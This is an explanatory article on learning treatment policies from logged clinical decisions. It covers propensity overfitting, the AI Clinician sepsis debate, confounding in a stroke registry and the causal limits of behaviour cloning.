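Suppose a log records whether each of 1,000 patients is mildly or severely ill, and 500 are severely ill. Under the doctors' current treatment, 90% of mild patients and 40% of severe patients survive, or 65% overall. A severe patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a low dose, and none in this log did. A low dose would reduce severe patients' survival to 20%.

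A policy could treat mild patients as the doctors do but give every severe patient a low dose. Its dose differs from the doctors' for every severe patient in the log, so those patients get a weight of zero. The self-normalised estimate then uses only the mild patients and comes to 90%, but the policy's true value is 55%, which is worse than the doctors' 65%.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) calls this propensity overfitting. A policy can change what happens to severe patients but not how many arrive. The weights should therefore average 1 among severe patients and among mild ones, but the usual objective doesn't enforce this.

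Several obvious remedies don't work. If the analyst checks the policy on another 1,000 patients from the same hospital, there is a 61% chance that none of the severe patients received a low dose, in which case the estimate will be wrong again. Adding a constant to every reward raises every self-normalised estimate by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Setting a minimum propensity helps only if the propensity model is accurate, and a model fitted to data with many mild patients on low doses might give severe patients a 2% probability of a low dose too.

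Liu and colleagues instead restrict the policy class. A policy may choose an action for a patient only if the log contains a patient within distance $\delta$ who received it. This rules out the low dose for severe patients. If the policy's probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the weights of the patients within $\delta$ of any logged patient must add up to at least

$$1-\delta L|\mathcal A|,$$

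where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. If this number is positive, no group of similar patients can drop out completely. With 25 actions, $\delta L$ has to be below 0.04.

The method was tested on a simulator of brain tumours with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, where each policy could be run to find its true value. On a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best policy found by direct experimentation scores 100, the method scored 96. Two other weighting methods scored 77, and their estimates on validation data were about 16 points too high. In a version where the recorded state contained everything relevant, the method scored 90, while a cautious method that predicts long-term rewards scored 100.

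In a log of sepsis treatment, they also measured how much weight the learned policies put on patients who died. These patients had 0.1% and 0.3% of the total weight under the other two methods, and 2.8% under the restricted one. Even 2.8% implies that 97% of patients would survive under the learned policy, compared with about 81% of the clinicians' patients in the test data, so some of the overfitting probably remains.

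### Other ways to limit the search

Another approach is to penalise distance from the human policy. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, first fit a model with parameters $\hat\theta_0$ to the logged actions, ignoring the rewards. They then choose the parameters $\theta$ of a new policy to maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)}{\max\{\mu(a_i\mid x_i),\tau\}}\,r_i-\lambda\lVert\theta-\hat\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

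A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Ordinary regularisation penalises the distance from zero instead, which pulls the policy towards random choice. In experiments on image classification, the new penalty worked better whenever the logging policy was better than random choice, and estimating $\hat\theta_0$ from the log did little harm. But these experiments used the true propensities in the weights, and London and Sandler give no guarantee for estimated ones.

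Lower confidence bounds penalise a policy for the noise in its estimated value rather than for its distance from the human's policy. In the example with three policies, subtracting 1.645 standard errors from each estimate gives 0.58, 0.49 and 0.54, so the policy closest to the human's has the highest bound. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) combines this kind of caution with smoothed weights, which are less variable but introduce some bias.

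But a confidence bound doesn't protect against missing records. The estimate for the harmful low-dose policy comes from 500 similar patients, so its standard error is only 0.013 and its lower bound is still 88%. London and Sandler point out that a policy could even have zero variance by avoiding every logged action, although plain weighting would then give it zero reward. Requiring a minimum effective sample size has the same weakness, since the low-dose policy's is 500, but it does exclude more extreme cases. When Liu and colleagues removed their minimum of 200 in the sepsis study, one method produced a policy with an estimated survival rate of 96% and an effective sample size of 1.3.

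*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the new policy abstain from some decisions. The method uses half of the data to find the best-scoring policy and others that score almost as well. For each of these others, it creates a version that keeps the decisions that match the best policy's and abstains on the rest. It then uses the second half of the data to choose a version. For example, if the best policy treats patients with a risk score above 5 and another good policy treats those above 6, the chosen version might abstain for patients with scores between 5 and 6.

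For the analysis, abstaining earns the average reward of a coin toss between the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$. With doubly robust scores, the regret is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}+\frac{\mathrm{Err}^2}{p\,\kappa^2}.$$

Here every propensity lies between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$, $\delta$ is now the chance that the bound fails, and Err is an upper limit on the product of the errors in the fitted models. The first term shrinks almost like $1/n$, much faster than $n^{-1/2}$. But this improvement depends on the bonus for abstaining. A bonus of 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100, and without a bonus the rate is about $n^{-1/2}$ again.

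The doctors can decide the cases where the policy abstains. Sawarni and colleagues test the combined policy on held-out records and adopt it only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero. In simulations with known propensities, they wrongly adopted a policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 records or more, their method found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, simply testing the highest-scoring policy worked better. Abstention doesn't protect against a mistake shared by all the policies that look good, because they don't disagree there.

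### Choosing only what clinicians often do

Matsson and colleagues avoid most of the search. They keep the $k$ most common treatments for each kind of patient and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\hat\mu(a\mid x)}{Z_k(x)},$$

where $Z_k(x)$ is the total estimated probability of the $k$ treatments. Every allowed treatment then has a weight of $1/Z_k(x)$. If there are $K$ treatments, the $k$ most common must have a total probability of at least $k/K$, so the weight for one decision can't exceed $K/k$. With 25 treatments and $k=3$, the limit is about 8.3.

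This version doesn't use the rewards to choose treatments, so it can't favour those whose outcomes were good by luck. A second version can, because it picks whichever of the $k$ treatments had the best average outcome among similar patients.

| Policy | Effective sample size, arthritis | Effective sample size, sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Most common treatment | 406 | 64 |
| Three most common, rescaled | 639 | 629 |
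| Best outcome among the three | 17 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning methods | 3 to 7 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 1.3 | 1.6 |

For sepsis, where survival scored 100 and death −100, the random policy had an average estimate of 97.9, compared with 71.6 for the clinicians. The random policy's estimate had an effective sample size of 1.6, so it depends on one or two patients, who probably survived, and is not evidence that doctors should choose doses at random.

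### When the human policy is poor

These safeguards keep the new policy close to the humans' policy or to the recorded data, which may be a drawback if the humans are often wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same chart, and 50% would survive on treatment A and 80% on treatment B. Doctors usually choose A, and there is no confounding.

| Safeguard | If 300 patients received B | If one patient received B |
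|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance | Moves towards B, but only slightly if the penalty is strong | Stays close to A |
| Lower confidence bound | Chooses B | Keeps A |
| Abstention | Chooses B | Leaves the choice to the doctors, who usually choose A |
| Restriction to actions taken nearby | Allows B, and the data favour it | Allows B, but one patient's outcome decides whether it looks good |
| Most common treatment | Always chooses A | Always chooses A |

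In the first case, 59% of the doctors' patients survive. Making the most common treatment standard would reduce this to 50%, because the minority of doctors who were right would have to switch. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may not improve on current practice. Choosing the better of the two most common treatments would correct the mistake here, but only because there is no confounding.

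If nobody had ever received B, none of these methods could discover from the log that it was better.

### Why a held-out sample shares the confounding

An analyst can avoid the inflated winning estimate by choosing a policy on one part of the log and evaluating it on records held out from that choice. Among three equally good policies, the winner's estimate would then average 0.60, their true value. The inflation returns if the analyst tries many policies on the held-out records and reports the best.

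But the same doctors made the decisions in both parts of the log, using the same unrecorded information. In the earlier example of unrecorded severity, both halves of a random split would wrongly rank treating no one above treating everyone. Agreement between the halves would only show that the estimates are not very noisy.

Searching for a better policy can make confounding worse, because the search favours treatments that doctors reserve for patients who look well. Matsson and colleagues warn that confounding could inflate the estimates for their outcome-guided policies.

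Several estimators can agree and still be wrong if the log omits something that affected both the decisions and their outcomes. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) use logs from tutoring systems to learn how difficult an exercise to give each student, and they treat agreement between estimators as a sign of reliability. But students may choose some exercises themselves, and they may know things about their ability that the log doesn't show. If a student picks a hard exercise because she has already studied the topic, her success will make hard exercises look more suitable for other students with the same record, whichever estimator the analyst uses.

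## What happened when these methods were applied to clinicians' records?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best balance of the two for each patient, and doctors vary widely in what they give. This variation and a large public database of intensive-care records made sepsis the standard test of policy learning from clinicians' decisions.

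### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a policy they called the AI Clinician from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the steps into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers built a model of the illness by counting how patients moved between states after each action, then solved it for the policy with the highest expected reward. They excluded actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state.

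The researchers evaluated the AI Clinician's policy with self-normalised weighting, and estimated the doctors' propensities from how often each dose occurred in each state. The policy recommends a single dose at each step, so any patient whose doctor departed from it even once would get a weight of zero. To avoid this, the researchers assumed that the policy would choose the recommended dose 99% of the time and another dose otherwise. If the remaining 1% is split evenly among the other 24 doses, one departure still makes the numerator of a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

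The researchers built 500 versions of the model and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 hospitals, where the only available outcome was survival to discharge. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

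By a rough calculation, the AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. Rewards lose 1% of their value for each step of delay, so survival at the end of an 18-step record is worth $100\times0.99^{17}\approx84.3$. In the test hospitals, 83.6% of patients survived, which on this scale is worth about 56.6, very close to the doctors' estimated value.

The result also depended on the estimate of the doctors' policy. When the researchers kept the AI policy fixed and tried 500 estimates of the doctors' policy, the AI policy's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4% of the estimates.

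### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Earlier the same year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had warned about this kind of estimate in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Komorowski and two other AI Clinician researchers were co-authors. The team learned a similar policy from MIMIC-III and checked which test patients had nonzero weight in the estimate. Of 3,855 patients, only 25 on average had doctors who followed the policy's recommendation at every step. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate mostly described short stays. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched every decision for only 167 patients.

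The doubly robust estimator was less noisy, but it did not solve the problem because it relied on a model whose predictions were so optimistic that they implied no deaths. The learned policies were also unstable. In a version with 100 states, rerunning the clustering from a different random starting point produced a policy that matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

Komorowski and colleagues' second argument for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality in the same way against the difference between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, for one that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. All three plots had the same shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive much larger doses, while most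 recommended doses are small. The difference therefore mainly measures how much the patient received, and so how sick the patient was.

### Why giving no drugs looked best

The AI Clinician paper also included a policy of giving no fluids and no vasopressors, and in most of the 500 models this policy scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with the patient model or the evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019) replied that, because of the weighting, the policy's score came only from patients who received neither treatment, and that these were the healthiest.

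In the earlier low-dose example, severe patients were missing from the estimate because one action was very rare. In a long record, they can be missing even if no single choice is rare. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 mild and 2,000 severe patients, each with 13 decisions. At each decision, a mild patient has a 95% chance of receiving no drugs, and a severe patient has a 50% chance. About 1,027 mild patients will go untreated throughout, but each severe patient has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of going untreated, so almost four in five such logs will contain no untreated severe patient.

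Suppose also that 95% of mild patients survive with or without drugs, while severe patients survive 65% of the time under the doctors' care and 10% of the time without drugs. The doctors' survival rate is then 80%, and the zero-drug policy's true rate is 52.5%. But most logs contain no untreated severe patient, so the self-normalised estimate for the zero-drug policy is about 95%. If one such patient does appear, their weight in the estimate is about four times the combined weight of all the untreated mild patients, and the estimate depends mainly on whether that one person lived.

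The two groups disagreed about whether the AI Clinician had the same advantage. Jeter and colleagues argued that a policy can avoid being penalized for hard cases by choosing different treatments from the ones doctors gave. Komorowski and colleagues answered that if this bias were important, their policy would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

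Neither reply is convincing. A patient can drop out of the estimate just as easily when the policy recommends a higher dose than the doctor gave as when it recommends a lower one. If doctors choose the recommended dose 5% of the time at each step, they will do so twice in a row for only about one patient in 400.

Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the AI Clinician on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. Estimated mortality was about 30% under its recommendations, compared with 40% for the doctors, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on a narrower group, and that one patient is weak evidence. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

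Matsson and Johansson later evaluated a replica of the AI Clinician with six models of the doctors' behaviour. All except logistic regression gave similar results. The AI Clinician and the zero-drug policy both appeared better than the doctors, and the zero-drug policy did especially well. Replacing one reasonable propensity model with another therefore did not remove the anomaly.

For two of their ten prototype patients, the AI Clinician recommended moderate fluids with a low dose of vasopressor. Doctors never gave that combination to such patients, so the records held no evidence about how it would affect them. For a third patient, who was fairly healthy and whom doctors would usually leave untreated, the AI Clinician recommended fluids, so the few similar patients who did receive them got large weights. The original researchers had excluded actions that were rare within each of their 750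 states, but one state can contain patients whom doctors would treat differently. So Jeter and colleagues were right that the AI Clinician's estimate also left out some patients, although this doesn't establish how good its recommendations were.

### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

Researchers continued to report large gains, including a 10-point improvement for sepsis in 2024. Rhee (2026) was more sceptical and, in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tried to make an apparent gain disappear. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 large Korean hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six treatment strategies, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward was based mainly on a disability score three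 months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

Weighting was useless here because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, which would be about 94 patients. Rhee instead used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which extends the reward model to sequences. It first predicts the reward that follows the last decision, then uses those predictions to value the decision before it, assuming that the target policy makes all later choices. Like any reward model used alone, it has no weighted records to correct its mistakes.

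| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome, baseline prognosis removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and penalty, baseline prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, baseline prognosis removed | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

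To remove the effect of baseline prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 variables that did not include treatment. The new reward was the difference between predicted and actual disability. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in disability at three months, so the original reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival.

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. The reward partly reflects how ill the patient was to begin with, and the evaluation wrongly attributes part of that to treatment. Severity was hidden in the earlier bedside example, but here it is in the record. A sensitivity analysis for unrecorded factors does not test for this error, and the gain of 0.0101 passed one easily. That analysis was weak in any case, because it calculated the strength of the effect by dividing the gain by its standard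 error. A larger sample could therefore make the same tiny gain look more robust to confounding.

Removing baseline prognosis works as a test because it should make no difference. Let $f(x_0)$ be the prediction from a patient's condition on arrival. Both policies treat the same patients, so subtracting it lowers both values equally:

$$\big(V(\pi)-\mathbb E[f(x_0)]\big)-\big(V(\mu)-\mathbb E[f(x_0)]\big)=V(\pi)-V(\mu).$$

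The best possible policy is also the same under both rewards. If the estimated gain falls substantially, either the evaluation failed to separate severity from treatment or training produced a different policy, and in both cases the original gain is unreliable.

At three months, the original reward included a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which the adjusted reward dropped, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the adjustment. The one-year rewards had neither, so the fall in the gain from +0.0133 to −0.0004 is stronger evidence. Even the original gains were small. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of a point.

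There are other reasons for caution. The study has one author and covers one registry, whose hospitals follow guidelines closely and may have had little room to improve. Over 98% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so the problem was barely sequential. The p-values come from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients, which probably makes them too small. Rhee treats the removal of prognosis as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of the treatment's benefit, because it might also remove up to 27% of a real effect. Restoring that much would raise the three-month gain only from 0.0033 to about 0.0045. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes for any of the treatments compared.

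### What four-hour steps hide

Jeter and colleagues had also criticised the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, a nurse can start a vasopressor and the pressure can recover, all within one step. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, which could teach a model to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

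*Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper in npj Digital Medicine by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, describes a related mistake in sepsis research. If a model pairs the average blood pressure from noon to 4 p.m. with the dose given in the same period, some of the readings may have been taken after the dose. The model then learns to choose a dose using information that no doctor had yet. The paper proposes shifting the data by one step, so that measurements from noon to 4 p.m. are paired with the dose from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the paper, reports that the error led to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states and affected more than 80% of existing studies.

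Shifting the data keeps future information out of the model's input, but it can reverse cause and effect. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When nurses or doctors raised the insulin for a patient whose blood sugar was too high, they typically did so within about 14 minutes. In over 70% of such cases, the measurement and the adjustment fell within the same step. After the shift, the adjustment appears to respond to the previous step's blood sugar, and the high reading that prompted it appears to be its result.

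Frost and colleagues then measured the effect by running each learned policy on virtual patients in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. All the policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. The two reinforcement learning methods did better than that clinician when trained on data with the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate on data with the original timing, but on data grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. It could not detect the distortion because it used the same distorted records as the training. The effect may differ in hospitals, because the simulated clinician acted at random intervals, while real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse.

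Shorter steps distort the record less but make weighting harder. A 46-hour stay has 46 hourly decisions but only six eight-hour ones, so there are many more chances for the policy and the doctor to disagree. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared four step lengths on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. The doctors' value was 94.09, where 100 would mean that everyone survived. These are the results for policies trained with a nearest-neighbour model of the doctors and tested at their own step length:

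| Step | Estimated value (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47 to 97.90) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.16 (92.64 to 97.11) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.92 (92.53 to 96.73) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.06 (92.00 to 95.71) | 306 |

Sun and Tang favour steps of one or two hours, which did best overall when they also tested policies on data with other step lengths. But all four intervals in the table include the doctors' value, and the highest estimate has the smallest effective sample size. Part of the difference in sample size comes from their selection rule, which set a lower minimum for shorter steps. In their validation data, estimated survival approached 100% as the effective sample size became small, much as it had for the AI Clinician.

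### Tests on new patients

Few learned policies have been tested in trials. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that applied reinforcement learning to health records. Three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, one of them for insulin delivery in diabetes. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

Research on vasopressin, a drug that doctors often add when norepinephrine is not enough, has produced a simpler recommendation, which is to start it earlier. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS) used reinforcement learning to choose the timing. According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was lower and organ failure was less severe was associated with 19% lower odds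 of death in hospital than usual care. If 40% of patients died under usual care, this would correspond to a death rate of about 35%.

OVISS analysed existing records, so patients who started vasopressin early may have differed in unrecorded ways. Natalie Achamallah, who directs critical care education at a Californian health system, told the magazine that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. She pointed out that guidelines already favour an earlier start. Still, a rule about when to start one drug is much easier to test in a randomised trial than a policy with 25 possible doses every four hours.

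### Which checks exposed the false gains?

Testing the AI Clinician at other hospitals did not expose the problem, probably because doctors there also gave the sickest patients more treatment. The lower confidence bound used to select the policy didn't help either. The most revealing check, and one of the easiest, was to evaluate a policy that everyone knows is bad, such as giving no treatment. If a method ranks that policy above the doctors' decisions, there is little reason to trust it when it ranks a new policy above them.

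Counting the patients an estimate relied on was nearly as useful. Rhee suggests not relying on weighting if the effective sample size is below 10% of the records. The 25 patients Gottesman and colleagues found were 0.6% of their test set. Of the four policies Sun and Tang compared, only the one with eight-hour steps would meet Rhee's threshold, at about 11%, and its estimated value was no higher than the doctors'.

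When an analyst uses fitted Q-evaluation instead, there may be no weights to inspect. Removing baseline prognosis from the reward showed that the gain in the stroke registry was doubtful, and running the policies in a simulator revealed the errors caused by four-hour steps. Neither check can find a confounder that is missing from the records, such as the healthier habits that may have biased the observational hormone study. Only a randomised trial revealed that study's mistake.

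## What goes wrong when a model copies human decisions?

*Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict the human's action from the recorded context, as an analyst does to estimate missing propensities, and then samples actions from the model's predictions. It doesn't use rewards, unlike the methods so far, which evaluate a policy using its estimated reward. Cloning never divides by the fitted probabilities, so it doesn't need a record of the true ones, and small errors do little harm. In an earlier example, estimating a drug's propensity as 2% instead of 5% raised the inverse propensity estimate from 0.6 to 1.5. A clone with the same error would give the drug to 2% of patients instead of 5%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that changes its average reward by at most 0.03.

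### What copying gives up

A clone trained without rewards copies good decisions and habits alike. In the earlier example where doctors gave treatment A to 70% of patients although B was better, a perfect clone would also choose A 70% of the time, and it would do the same if A were better.

A clone can also do worse than the people it copies. In the hospital where doctors saw each patient's severity but never recorded it, about 74% of patients survived. Since all the charts are identical, a clone can only choose half of the patients at random to treat, and about 71% survive. It matches the doctors' treatment rate but often treats the wrong patients.

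Copying also blends the decisions of people who had different aims. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, describe recordings of drivers that omit the speed limit. If half the recordings come from roads with a limit of 50 km/h and half from roads with a limit of 110, a model that predicts a single speed will drive at about 80 on both. A model that predicts probabilities would avoid the average, but its choice between 50 and 110 would not depend on the road's limit. Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, give the example of teachers who adapt to how each student learns. If the records hold only grades and demographics, a model that copies the teachers learns one way of teaching all students with the same grades and demographics.

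### The prize and the frog

A model that copies a better-informed expert can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and $\theta$ denotes the box that contains it. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show which box $a$ the expert opened and what was inside, but not $\theta$.

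Every box in the recordings turned out to hold the prize. A model that fits them perfectly therefore gives each box a probability of one half before the expert chooses, and predicts a prize with certainty afterwards:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1.$$

This is correct as long as the expert does the choosing, because the choice reveals $\theta$. But if the model chooses, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it still predicts a prize with certainty. A random choice says nothing about $\theta$, so the correct formula keeps the original probabilities:

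$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12.$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that the action came from outside the process that produced the recordings. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake *self-delusion* and distinguish it from ordinary observational confounding. Both involve a hidden variable, but the biased value estimates in earlier sections are wrong before a new policy acts. In self-delusion, the model predicts the expert correctly, and the error appears only when the model's own actions enter the history it predicts from.

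Over many decisions, the error can reinforce itself. In a second example, a slot machine has one arm that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model, which doesn't know which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the likelihood of the pull and the loss together is $0.6\times0.25=0.15$ if arm 3 is best and $0.1\times0.75=0.075$ if any particular other arm is. The probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, even though the pull lost. If the model counts only the result, the probability falls to about 8%.

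Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these it pulled the same bad arm 19 times. When it learned only from the results, it was choosing the best arm almost every time by the last five rounds of all three runs. The correct rule for the next action is to sample from

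$$P\big(a_{t+1}\mid do(a_1,\dots,a_t),\,o_1,\dots,o_t\big),$$

where $o_t$ is the result of action $t$.

It is unclear how a model can learn this rule from fixed recordings. If the model pulls arm 2 where the expert pulled arm 4, the recording doesn't include what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with arm 2 may come from a machine with a different best arm, so switching to it would bring back the error. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem, which they described as open in 2021. The problem matters less if the results quickly reveal the hidden variable.

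### When can a copy match the expert?

A model can sometimes copy human decisions successfully even when information is missing. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test for when this is possible. The test requires a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, but it doesn't require recorded rewards.

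Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings contain the cars' speeds and positions, $Z$, and the driver's acceleration, $X$. They don't contain the reward, $Y$, or the tail light of the car in front, $L$, which the driver could see.

| Role of the tail light | Arrows | Can a copy match the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the driver and the reward | $Z\to L$, $Z\to X$, $L\to X$, $Z\to Y$, $X\to Y$, $L\to Y$ | No |
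| Affects only the driver | The same without $L\to Y$ | Yes, by copying $P(X\mid Z)$ |

To see why the first graph fails, suppose each variable is 0 or 1. The driver earns a reward of 1 by accelerating when $Z$ and $L$ are equal and holding back when they differ, and always does so. For either value of $Z$, the tail light $L$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a clone that sees only $Z$ accelerates half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

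In the second graph, the clone still disagrees with the driver in many individual cases, but the disagreements don't change the distribution of rewards.

In general, the copier needs a set of variables that it can see before acting and that explains every connection between the expert's action $X$ and the reward $Y$, apart from the action's own effect. To check a set, one deletes the arrows that leave $X$ in the causal graph and checks whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given those variables. If they are, copying the expert's action probabilities given those variables produces the same distribution of rewards as the expert's. If no such set exists, the graph alone can't guarantee a successful copy. The distribution of the logged data sometimes still makes one possible, for example if the log contains a variable through which the action has its whole effect on the reward.

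Adding inputs can make a copy worse. In a simulated version of the motorway example, the log also records whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car reacts to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather affects the reward. Among cases where the left car brakes, the tail light is related to the weather, which creates a false link between the driver's action and the reward. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the copy's distribution of rewards and the driver's. It was 0.0018 when the copy used only the speed of the car in front and 0.2937 when it also used the left car's braking.

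*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to several decisions in a row. A later decision can sometimes make up for an earlier one that a model can't copy. Suppose a triage nurse assigns an urgency level based on how a patient looks, and a doctor then chooses a treatment based on that level. A model that replaces the nurse but has no data on the patient's appearance can't reliably assign the right level. But if a blood test arrives before the doctor's decision and captures everything about the patient's appearance that matters for survival, a model that replaces the doctor can use the test and ignore the urgency level. This works if the urgency level affects survival only through the doctor's treatment.

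The extended test is also exact, but it describes what could happen in the worst case. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for a graph of this kind. When they chose the copy's inputs with their test, the average gap between the expert's reward and the copy's was 0.04 percentage points, about what sampling error would produce. When they used every available variable, the gap was 0.26 points. This bias is real but small, so a copy that fails the test may still do quite well.

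The main practical difficulty is that someone has to know the causal graph. It can also help to know when one variable stops affecting another. Jamshidi and colleagues note that in heavy traffic a driver's speed doesn't depend on the speed limit, so a model copying the driver can succeed there without knowing the limit. But they proved that deciding whether imitation is possible with such exceptions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

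### Noise that the expert did not see either

Some hidden factors change the recorded action without the expert knowing about them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline tickets. An expert sets the profit margin using knowledge of holidays and events that are missing from the data. The final price also includes fluctuating operating costs, which the expert doesn't know when setting the margin. A model that copies the expert well should try to infer the holidays from past prices but not imitate the fluctuations in cost.

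Let $s_t$ be the recorded state, $u_t$ what only the expert sees, and $\eta_t$ the noise. The recorded action is $a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+\eta_t$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. A clone that uses the history $h_t$ learns

$$\mathbb E[a_t\mid h_t]=\mathbb E[\pi_E(s_t,u_t)\mid h_t]+\mathbb E[\eta_t\mid h_t].$$

The first term is the best available guess at the expert's intention. The second is a bias, which arises because the noise also affects the recorded state and so leaves traces in the history. If noise from $k$ steps ago is unrelated to noise now, the older history can serve as an instrument. The method looks for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

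$$\mathbb E[a_t-\pi(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}]=0.$$

Shao and colleagues tested this on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each. In the pricing task, ordinary cloning earned little more than random actions, whether or not it used the history. Their method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and when the noise lasted 20 steps, their method did about as well as one that ignores the expert's private information.

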